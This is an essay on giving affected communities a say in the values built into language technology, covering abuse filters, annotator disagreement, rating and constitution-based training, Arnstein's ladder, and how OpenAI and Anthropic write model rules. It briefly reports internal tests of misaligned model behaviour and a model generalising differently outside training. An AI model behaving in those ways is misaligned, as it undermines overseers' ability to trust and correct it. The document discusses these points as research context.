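# Participation of affected communities in the ethics of language technology

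## What it means to take part in the ethics of language technology

Language technology is software that processes human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition, content filters and chatbots. The makers of each system choose its goals, deciding, for example, what counts as a good translation, which posts to take down or what a chatbot should refuse to discuss. In this field, participation means giving the people affected by these choices a say in them, which they have rarely had. Researchers who work on participation borrow many of their ideas from two older movements, the trade-union computing projects of 1970s Scandinavia and the 1960s fight over who should plan American cities.

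### Where values enter a filter

The makers of a filter that removes abusive posts from a social network, for example, must decide what it should look for. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, distinguishes hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, from toxicity, a wider category that includes ordinary rudeness. A toxicity filter will remove a good deal of swearing between friends, while a hate-speech filter should leave the swearing alone and catch a calmly worded sentence that ties a person's worth to their skin color. Neither choice is neutral, and neither is the decision to delete posts automatically when the same software could queue them for a human moderator.

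The examples used to train the software can also skew what it learns. In one hate-speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues discuss, a single author had written 90 per cent of the racist tweets, so a program trained on it may learn that person's habits of speech and miss other people's racism. People who post abuse often name the group they are attacking, so a program can also learn to treat the word "black" alone as a sign of hate. The audit found commercial services doing this.

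Annotators then mark each example as abusive or not. Some projects recruit them from the targeted group, assuming its members will judge more faithfully. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested that assumption on reclaimed slurs, insults that the target group has taken over for its own use. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs and collected judgments from 21 annotators, each a member of a community that the slur targets. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). A value of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

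The sample is tiny, and the researchers drew it from networks of people who work in AI, so the figures don't represent wider opinion. But a filter usually trains on one label per post, and these six people disagree about the n-word. Whoever combines their verdicts into one label, by majority vote or by siding with the most cautious, makes a moral decision, usually without acknowledging it.

Choosing how to measure a toxicity filter's success is also an ethical decision. The filter gives each post a score, and the operator picks the cut-off above which posts are removed. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of queer slang whose examples are all harmless. At the same cut-off of 0.5, one classifier marked 7.81 per cent of them as toxic and another marked 31.16 per cent. An overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on queer slang. Suppose the second classifier receives 10,000 harmless posts,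 200 of them in queer slang, and wrongly removes 31 per cent of those 200 and 1 per cent of the rest. It makes 62 plus 98 mistakes, an overall error rate of only 1.6 per cent, even though the people who wrote in queer slang had nearly a third of their posts removed.

Raising the cut-off for removing posts would spare some legitimate ones but let more abuse through. The services that Hartmann and colleagues audited already made both kinds of error. They removed reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), but missed hate in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. No dataset can settle how many wrongful deletions are acceptable to avoid missing one threat. Many researchers have in effect let one company decide, by using scores from Perspective as their standard of toxicity. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, and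 is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Finally, people can take part by writing the rules that a filter applies. Some filters have a fixed definition of "unsafe" built in. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead describes a model that applies whatever written policy its operator supplies. The guide recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, ideally in 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and warns against vague words such as "generally". Since the operator can change the policy without retraining the model, a person who knows nothing about machine learning could write a rule on reclaimed slurs and see it take effect the same day. However, the guide lists only engineers, programme managers, developers and policy staff as its intended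 users.

### Training a chatbot from ratings or from a constitution

A chatbot composes its own sentences, so rules about deletion cover only part of the issue. It is first trained on a large amount of text, from which it learns to predict the next word. It can then write fluently but has no consistent way of answering people, so developers give it one in a second stage of training.

One way to do so is to train on human ratings. The model writes two answers to the same question and an annotator picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *s*. They fit it so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

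1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either, and if one leads by a point, the chance that the annotator prefers it is about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to raise its answers' scores. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the annotators' choices.) This process has a political effect because it favours the majority's preference. If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer A, then A gets the higher score, and the finished chatbot tends to give answers like A to everyone, including people who would have agreed with the other 30.

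Annotators' rankings express more than their own views. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these rankings become the "human preferences" that guide a model, but that a project manager or client often chooses which values the annotators should put first.

The other method replaces many of the ratings with a constitution, a written set of principles that a language model learns to follow. In outline, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in the light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then does the annotator's job of comparing pairs of answers and picking the one that better fits the principles, and the developers train it on those choices. Developers vary the steps and can combine both methods. People who want to influence the first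 method have to be annotators or help instruct them, while those who want to influence the second have to help write the constitution.

### Users, suppliers of data and everyone else

An affected community is a group whose lives a technology changes, whether or not its members use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works with a similar idea. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the roles in the agency's framework for managing AI risks, separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who may never interact with the system at all. (The framework dates from 2023, and according to NIST's *Audience* (2023) a revision is in progress.)

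Ziems and colleagues add the people who supply data. Annotators do this knowingly and for pay, while "data subjects" wrote something on the internet that ended up in a training set, often without their consent or even knowledge. The same survey also describes people who are affected by a system they don't use, such as a patient whose doctor takes clinical notes with the help of a model. Any mistake the model makes goes into the patient's record.

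The abuse filter's users are the platform's moderators and members. Its data comes from annotators and from people who wrote old posts. Someone threatened by name in a post may not have an account on the platform. Some people will be in all of these positions at once, and their wish for fewer deletions as authors may conflict with what they want as targets.

*COACT*, a roadmap for developing language AI together with the people who speak the language, warns that the word "community" makes groups sound more uniform than they are, since most have their own disagreements and power structures. The annotators who could not agree on the n-word are one example. Whenever a project chooses its participants, it faces the question of who may speak for such a group.

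### Participatory design and mutual learning

In participatory design, the people who will live with a technology share in the decisions about its design. Its history begins with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, which in 1970 engaged Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician who had co-invented object-oriented programming, to study computerisation from the workers' point of view. Nygaard had realised that employers were benefiting from his software while their workers might suffer from it. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe the study as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers.

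*In Memory of Kristen Nygaard* (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, 2003) recounts one of the project's discoveries. Workers had complained that their employer expected more and more weekend overtime, and no one seemed to know why. The project members found that the planning periods in the production control software ended on Mondays, so workers had to clear the week's backlog over the weekend. The firm had imported the software without modification, and nobody had noticed the effect. The union got the deadline moved to Thursdays. No manager had intended the harm, which came from a default setting, and the search for its cause began because the affected workers complained. The project also produced the first local agreement that gave a union the right to information about new computer systems and a part in their development. National agreements copied it, and a Norwegian law that took effect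 in 1977 contains similar rights.

Such rights turned out not to be enough. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, a critical history of the Scandinavian projects, explain that unions could bargain over technology but still had to choose from what vendors sold, so the next projects tried to design alternatives. In UTOPIA, which began in 1981, union members from the newspaper trade worked with researchers on software for page make-up and images. Formal system descriptions failed because they were too abstract for the two sides to discuss. Mock-ups worked better. The group built a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer, and the graphic workers showed what they needed by acting out their work.

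The vendor in the UTOPIA project ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial product. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who had all worked on the project, describe its main results as the design method and what the union learned. Union members came to know the pros and cons of the new technology at least as well as their employers did. In what designers call mutual learning, participants learn what the technology can do while designers learn how participants live and work. The Florence project (1984–87), which built systems with hospital nurses, treated this as essential because nurses and programmers could not otherwise communicate. If the makers of an abuse filter worked this way, speakers would learn how little a classifier can infer from a post without context, and developers would learn how friends use a slur with each other.

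Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticize the tradition, including their own Florence project. They argue that UTOPIA served one craft at the expense of others in the same building, so designing with that one group did not make the workplace democratic. The women who typed up the journalists' copy might have gained from the new technology by taking on some of the graphic workers' tasks, but it is hard to find any trace of that idea in the work agreements the project approved.

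Scale is a newer difficulty. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to revive the Scandinavian approach, but concede that no community process can realistically overcome the cost of training the largest models, which can exceed a billion dollars. They concentrate instead on systems that developers adapt from those models for a particular place or profession. That focus seems right for training, but less clearly so for a constitution or a moderation policy, which is a text and costs little to amend.

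### Arnstein's ladder

Projects that call themselves participatory differ widely in how much they let participants decide. The usual scale for comparing them comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as citizen power and arranges its forms on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation. The middle three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein called tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of real power.

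On the bottom rungs, officials use meetings to educate or "cure" the people who attend. In a hypothetical example from language technology, a platform puts a few gay users on an advisory panel, spends the sessions teaching them to avoid words that trigger the filter, and then mentions the panel in its publicity. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) refers to similar projects in AI more generally, in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

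In the middle band, people receive information and give their views, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. A platform that surveyed its users about reclaimed slurs but kept full control of the filter would be consulting them. Similarly, 21 people gave their verdicts in Chance and colleagues' study, but no moderation service had to respond, though the researchers never promised that one would. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives in this band, including user surveys and one-off consultations that create no enforceable right of influence. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2023 review that reached a similar conclusion about research projects.

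Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein objected that nothing obliged the planners to listen. She also distrusted surveys on their own. Mothers in poor districts kept asking for small playgrounds, she wrote, because nobody had told them that free health insurance was an option.

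Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Nekoto and colleagues, which produced machine translation for over 30 African languages, as an example of the top band. Contributors without formal training did part of the scientific work and helped create the datasets and tests, which is closer to partnership than consultation. *Going public* (2023) describes boards through which citizens govern a dataset and the technologies that developers build with it, and these would rank higher still.

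Arnstein's examples show what partnership requires. In Philadelphia, a residents' council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and could block plans from reaching the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. It also had more than $20,000 a month, enough to employ its own planners. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them, residents had forced the city to share it.

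Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also measures only who holds power, and a group in full control can still make bad decisions.

### Principles from specialists, decisions with affected people

This leads to two ways of doing ethics, which differ in who decides the values in a filter or chatbot. In the first, ethicists, lawyers and engineers agree on broad principles such as privacy or fairness, and staff turn these into instructions for annotators, a cut-off score and a policy text. Affected people may supply evidence. To decide whether a filter should allow reclaimed slurs, for example, the specialists might commission a study like Chance and colleagues', read it alongside the law, and draft a rule.

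In the second, affected people share in making the decision. Petti and colleagues describe this as shared authority that can last from a project's planning through its maintenance. The people the slur targets would help write the rule, and the company could not quietly overrule them. Because the annotators agreed so little, the people targeted would also need a procedure for deciding among themselves.

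People can be invited to a meeting whether or not they will have a part in the decisions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig quote three reasons for user participation from a 1977 paper: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives people realistic expectations and so reduces resistance, and it respects their right to take part in decisions that affect their work. Specialists can accept the first two reasons and still make every decision themselves, but accepting the third means giving up some of that control.

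NIST lists members of affected communities among the people who carry out AI design, along with data scientists and lawyers. For governance and oversight, it lists people with management, fiduciary and legal authority, such as senior leadership and the board of directors.

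## Dividing decisions between experts and affected people

At OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading chatbot developers, staff write and approve the rules, and outsiders may comment on them. Whether these roles should be reversed depends on which decisions need special knowledge and which need the consent of the people affected, and many decisions need both.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic write their rules

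The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may comment on the text or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can fill in feedback forms or publish criticism, and the company has also asked for their views directly, as in its survey of over 1,000 people, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes, but only its employees approve the text.

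The Spec also divides authority among the people who use a model. Users and the developers who build on the model can change its defaults but not its hard rules, which mostly forbid dangerous things such as helping to make a bomb. For example, a user who asks the chatbot for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, despite a default rule against abuse. This gives individuals a good deal of choice over their own conversations but no say to people who never open the chatbot, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with it.

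OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but the division of authority stayed much the same. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. People can only answer that if they can see the balance, and Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

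Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Colleagues wrote or revised other parts, and several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. The acknowledgements also name sixteen outside individuals who gave detailed feedback, among them legal scholars, AI researchers, a priest and a bishop, but no organisation that represents users or affected communities. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from "principals", but most affected people who don't use Claude are third parties, whose interests it should consider but who can't direct it.

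Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, described in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, so researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause to use the tool. Outsiders' ideas can therefore reach the laboratory quickly, but Anthropic chose whom to invite and hopes only that the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to amend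 the constitution.

### The case for expert authority

Unlike rules for employees, rules for a language model can become part of its training, which can teach the model more than the rules contain. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that the model would pick up a broader trait, caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A panel of citizens could easily adopt that rule for kind reasons and make the chatbot worse. OpenAI describes a related problem, in which a model gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in new situations. On this view, people who don't understand training shouldn't write the text of the rules.

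I would be more accurate to conclude that somebody must test a rule before adopting it.

A panel could draft the rule, engineers could train a small model on it and report what else changed, and the panel could then redraft. Something similar has worked at least once. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand Americans contributed principles for a model that Anthropic then trained. The model did as well on language and reasoning tasks as one trained on the company's own principles. But the principles in that experiment were far shorter than the 2026 constitution, so the result may not carry over.

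Another argument for experts is that some harms can't be seen in any single case. OpenAI notes that real use includes unusual situations that appear only at scale. A woman whose post disappears from a social network knows about one deletion, while the operator can see that the filter deletes posts in her dialect five times as often as other posts. But the operator can see this because it keeps the records, and it could show them to a panel of the dialect's speakers. The records also don't show why some people left the platform, and they contain nothing about people who never joined. In the Norwegian union project, the managers had access to the production software and still didn't notice that it caused the weekend overtime.

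OpenAI observes that nobody can keep a model's full behaviour, its training and its consequences in mind at once, which is why so many staff contribute. That supports having many authors with different knowledge, but they needn't all work for the same company. OpenAI also finds that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This is more encouraging for outsiders, though colleagues probably find it easier to agree than strangers would.

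The argument from rights is harder to answer. Speakers of a minority dialect could lose every vote among a platform's users, and a majority that finds their speech unpleasant could vote for a filter that removes it. For this reason, many countries do not let an ordinary majority override certain rights. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, similarly recommend that, for Claude, Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

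Yet limiting what majorities can decide doesn't mean that a company's staff should set the limits. States agree on human rights treaties, and courts that are meant to be independent of both parties interpret them, but according to another Lawfare article, no independent body rules on disputes about what an AI constitution means. Rights also conflict. Designing a filter means weighing one person's freedom of expression against another's safety, and the Universal Declaration doesn't set a threshold for this. A minority with reason to fear the majority might also prefer having its own veto to relying on specialists' goodwill.

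### The case for public authority

People who live with a system know things about it that its makers don't. A speaker of a dialect can often tell a threat from a joke between cousins when an engineer can't. Specialists may correctly reply that they can collect this knowledge as evidence and still make the decision themselves, and that affected people disagree with one another, as Chance and colleagues' annotators showed. People can also be right that a system harms them but wrong about the cause. But specialists who collect the evidence also write the questions, so they may never hear about a problem they didn't think to ask about.

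A company might lack the right to decide even if it were perfectly informed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it in. He considered several ways to find such principles, including democratic methods and a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. His argument requires fairness but doesn't always require participation, since a philosopher can carry out the thought experiment alone.

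The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in a rational discussion. He wanted people to actually hold these discussions, because nobody can reliably work out the result on everyone else's behalf. This is difficult for a chatbot that may affect hundreds of millions of people. Only a few hundred of them will ever take part, and the confident and well organised will talk most.

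In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks instead what leads people to accept a power over them. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that it is rightful. Research on procedural justice, mainly by the psychologist Tom Tyler, suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities give intelligible reasons and show neutrality and respect. But good procedure has limits. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, may make them less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

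If legitimacy is defined as a belief, a company might gain it merely by putting on a convincing show of consultation, which critics call participation-washing. Habermas's test at least depends on whether people would have good reasons to agree.

Defenders of the companies can also say that someone has to decide, and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. Abiri answers that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it governs, though he concedes that the form of a public alternative is unsettled. Developers can't postpone their decisions until it is settled, because any chatbot that people can talk to already answers some requests and refuses others.

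Public bodies may also want fewer safeguards than a company does. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The published constitution played no part, because it doesn't govern Anthropic's military models. Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion, since an elected government pressed for fewer limits and a private firm resisted. One department's demand isn't the result of public debate, but anyone who wants public institutions to make these decisions has to consider how the existing ones behave.

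Experts also have their own interests. One of the three goals in the Model Spec's preamble is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's more specific guidelines reflect concerns about commercial viability and reputation. Using independent specialists, such as academics or regulators, could remove much of the financial conflict of interest without a public vote. Affected people have interests too, and some speakers of a dialect send abuse in it.

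Independent specialists might still differ from other people in outlook. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The gap doesn't show who is right, since experts may be hopeful because they know more or because their careers benefit. The answers also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. But a profession that is three times as hopeful as the public may well weigh a technology's risks differently. Similar shares of both groups, 57 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the public, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

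### Can experts settle the facts and the public the values?

A common compromise is to let experts settle questions of fact and the public settle questions of value. Along similar lines, OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 posts in a dialect, of which 200 are abusive and 9,800 are not. The operator can choose between two cut-off scores.

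| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts caught | 180 | 140 |
| Abusive posts missed | 20 | 60 |
| Innocent posts removed | 980 | 196 |

Experts can supply every figure in the table, but choosing a cut-off also takes a value judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Experts might recommend the high cut-off because it makes fewer mistakes, 256 against 1,000, but counting mistakes this way treats a missed threat and a deleted joke as equally bad. By the same standard, a filter that removed nothing would be better still, because its only mistakes would be the 200 abusive posts it missed, yet few people who receive the abuse would accept that.

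To make the judgement explicit, let *w* be the number of wrongful removals that would be as bad as one missed abusive post. The harm is then 980 + 20*w* with the low cut-off and 196 + 60*w* with the high one. The two are equal when 40*w* = 784, so *w* = 19.6. Anyone who thinks a missed abusive post is more than 19.6 times as bad as a wrongful removal should choose the low cut-off, and anyone who puts the figure lower should choose the high one. (Below 1.4, it would be better to have no filter.)

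Testing the filter cannot determine the right value of *w*. Experts can narrow the disagreement by finding out how many people see a typical abusive post before a moderator deletes it, or how often appeals restore posts that were wrongly removed. They can also point out that a platform is inconsistent if its filter for another dialect implies a very different *w*. But a woman who receives threats and a man whose jokes keep disappearing could accept all these findings and still choose different values of *w*. The total also doesn't show who bears the harm, since 980 removals might affect 980 people once each or silence 20 people almost completely.

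The compromise has experts fill in the table and the public choose *w*, but the table's figure of 200 abusive posts depends on what the annotators counted as abuse. Suppose that 100 of those posts contain a slur that the dialect's speakers use among friends, and that the speakers judge all 100 to be innocent. Suppose also that the low cut-off had removed 90 of them and the high one 80. The low cut-off now catches 90 abusive posts and removes 1,070 innocent ones, while the high one catches 60 and removes 276. For each extra abusive post that the low cut-off catches, it wrongly removes about 26.5 extra innocent posts, up from 19.6. Someone who had settled on a *w* of 22 would have to switch from the low cut-off to the high one, though the software and the posts are the same.

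Experts also make value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this, because how sure they need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. An engineer who tests 300 posts in the dialect and reports no significant difference in error rates has accepted some risk of missing a real difference, a mistake that would harm the dialect's speakers. People's value judgements also depend partly on their factual beliefs. Some participants may choose a high *w* because they believe that online threats often lead to violence, which researchers can investigate.

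Even with an agreed definition of abuse, someone has to apply it to posts that nobody foresaw. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models with judges, who must weigh competing values when the rules and earlier cases support more than one answer. He warns that anyone with this power may act against the public's wishes, but says the public has to grant it to get decisions made. A community that helps write a definition therefore also needs to see how the filter applies it and be able to correct the filter.

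In practice the two groups have to work on the question in turns. Speakers of the dialect could define abuse with examples, and engineers could work out the table for each definition. The speakers might then see that a definition they liked would get many of their own posts deleted, and change it. This takes longer than giving each side half of the problem, but each side's work can change the other's half.

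### Advice, veto, joint decision and delegation

A project can divide authority differently for different decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly take advice from outsiders, which is the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder. Advice is defensible when a decision is easy to reverse and people who dislike the result can change it for themselves, as with a chatbot's default tone. It is a poor fit for a filter that deletes a tenth of the innocent posts in a dialect, particularly if its speakers can't change the setting and everyone they know is on the platform. Advisers should at least learn what the company did with their advice and why. Abiri suggests public records of changes to the rules, with reasons, and an impartial review for people who object.

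Giving an affected group a veto makes sense when the harm would fall mainly on that group and the existing situation is tolerable for everyone in the meantime. For example, a dialect's speakers might be allowed to block a platform from introducing an untested filter for their posts. But a veto protects whatever is already in place, including a bad filter. If people whose posts are deleted and people targeted by abuse could each block any change, the filter might never improve for either group.

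Experts can also reasonably hold a veto over rules that a model can't learn or that would seriously endanger outsiders. A majority of users shouldn't be able to vote for a chatbot that helps people build weapons, since the victims may not be users. A company might claim that a model can't learn a rule when teaching it would merely be expensive, so the company should have to publish its evidence and let specialists it doesn't pay examine the claim.

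A joint decision on the filter's definition of abuse and its cut-off is easier to defend, because the speakers and the engineers each lack something the other has. It takes more resources than asking the speakers for advice, since they need time, pay and their own technical advisers, much as the residents' council in Philadelphia needed a budget to hire planners. Both sides also need a way to resolve deadlocks. They could agree, for example, that a provisional cut-off lapses after six months unless both renew it, though they would first have to settle what replaces it.

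In delegation, a company or government commits in advance to accept another body's decision. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposal for a council whose constitutions developers would have to follow to receive certain US federal contracts. Developers could decline the contracts, and they could still offer models trained to other standards, but the proposal assumes that few would turn down such lucrative business. Delegation is most defensible when the developer stands to profit from one of the answers, or when the decision already belongs to someone else, as a community's decisions about its own language arguably do. The body that receives the power needs a limited remit, and the people it governs need a way to replace its members. A national council would still leave out most of the people affected by a chatbot used worldwide, such as users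 in Lagos or Manila, who could have no more say in the rules than they had when a company set them.

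## Choosing who takes part

Whoever recruits the members of a decision-making group has considerable influence over what it decides. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes several publics that a developer might listen to: the users of a product, the people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Jessica Dai, a researcher who ran a workshop on public feedback for AI at Berkeley in August 2026, argues that the choice affects which concerns come up and how to interpret them. A project can also start from an affected community, either by recruiting extra people from it or by working with its existing organisations.

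### Representative samples and small groups

A representative sample resembles the whole population in features such as age, gender and education. Ideally, researchers draw it at random, so that people who never use a product are as likely to be chosen as people who use it every day. Such a sample can support a claim about the population, for example that about 60 per cent of adults want a filter to leave reclaimed slurs alone. Dai considers polls useful for coarse judgements, but thinks it best not to trust them beyond one significant figure. One speaker at her workshop showed that users of Claude share AI experts' generally positive view of the technology, unlike a representative sample of Americans. A developer that listened only to its users would have missed this difference between them and the public.

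Random samples work badly for small groups. Suppose a community makes up 1 per cent of the population. A sample of 1,000 will include about 10 of its members, and could easily include 6 or 14. If 5 of the 10 approve of a filter, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.31,

or 31 points either way. The community's true level of approval could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. (The formula is rough for so few people, but exact methods give almost the same range here.) For the full sample of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points. Getting the community's margin down to 10 points would take about 96 of its members, and therefore a random sample of about 9,600 people.

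A national poll of 1,000 people might include only ten from the affected community. If a tenth of that community holds some view, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten holds it. If all ten object to a filter, they move the national result by only one point, which is less than its margin of error. The poll could therefore find broad public approval for a filter that everyone in the community opposes.

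A survey's margin of error covers only random sampling error. Many surveys recruit from a panel of people who signed up to answer questions online, rather than sampling the population at random, and then weight the answers to match the census. Weighting by age and education can't make up for a shortage of panel members who are blind or find reading difficult, unless researchers also weight by disability and literacy.

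### Recruiting more people from an affected group

The usual remedy is to make the community a larger share of the sample than it is of the population. If a project interviews 200 members and 990 other people, the margin of error for the community falls to 7 points. Suppose 80 per cent of the community opposes the filter, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Pooling all the answers would put opposition at 30 per cent, which is too high for the country, because the community makes up 17 per cent of the sample but only 1 per cent of the population. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 20, or 20.6 per cent.

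When a survey oversamples a community, weighting its answers back to its share of the population gives an accurate national figure but removes the extra influence the community seemed to have gained. Oversampling increases a group's influence only if decision-makers look at its answers separately. They should also decide in advance what to do if those answers conflict with the national result.

Oversampling a small group works best when researchers know where to find its members. Anthropic (2026) oversampled small states in a survey of 51,993 Americans, aiming for about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in some of the smallest. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 would include about two people from Wyoming. Even with oversampling, the margin of error was 9.1 points for Wyoming, compared with 0.6 for the country.

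There is no list of the people who use a reclaimed slur with their friends, so researchers cannot draw a random sample from one. To find 200 members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, a project would have to question about 20,000 people chosen at random, and some members would not admit to belonging, especially where the law or their neighbours might punish them for it. Most projects therefore advertise through clubs, forums and personal contacts, which is cheaper but reaches the more sociable and open members of the group. The usual formula for the margin of error does not apply to such a sample. Researchers can use it to learn what kinds of experience and argument exist in the community, but not how common they are.

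The operator of a filter has a better starting point because it knows which accounts had posts removed and which reported abuse. A random draw from both lists would reach people on each side of the trade-off, but it would miss those who have left the platform and those who put up with abuse without reporting it.

### Community organisations and their gatekeepers

Existing organisations, such as a union, a disability charity or a language association, can bring in people who would never answer a technology company's advertisement. Their staff may have years of experience of the problem, and can still be there to complain two years later if the company breaks its promises. When an organisation agrees to something, it claims to represent its members' views, and that claim is strong if they elect its leaders and can remove them. Its agreement is little guide to the views of people who never joined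 or who left after a quarrel. In the UTOPIA project, the union members represented the graphic workers well, but not the typists in the same building.

"Community" is a contested word. Petti and colleagues trace two meanings of it to the 19th century. One refers to natural local neighbourhoods and stresses conformity, while the other presents community as a progressive and democratic alternative. Researchers who rely on the first meaning may accept a village elder as the obvious spokesperson, while those who rely on the second would expect a vote. It can also be unclear who belongs to a community. Researchers working on a minority language have to decide whether to include emigrants, teenagers who mix the language with English, and adults whose parents stopped speaking it to them. All of these groups could reasonably expect a say in what counts as correct speech, and they would probably disagree.

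Religious leaders, elders and influencers often act as gatekeepers whose help or permission outsiders need to reach anyone else. Going around them may be disrespectful or impossible. But a gatekeeper can choose agreeable participants, and people might not criticise a leader in front of the person who invited them. Petti and colleagues warn that projects which struggle to reach marginalised people often engage with intermediaries instead.

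Consultation can easily leave out the people a service is meant for. M-PESA, an African mobile money service with 51 million customers, has been praised for seeking broad input from the start. Its first workshops, in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, brought together banks, microfinance organisations, charities, regulators and technology suppliers. These groups all knew something about people without bank accounts, but no such people are listed among the participants. The service still became hugely popular, so intermediaries can help to design something useful, but they are less suited to deciding which risks other people should accept.

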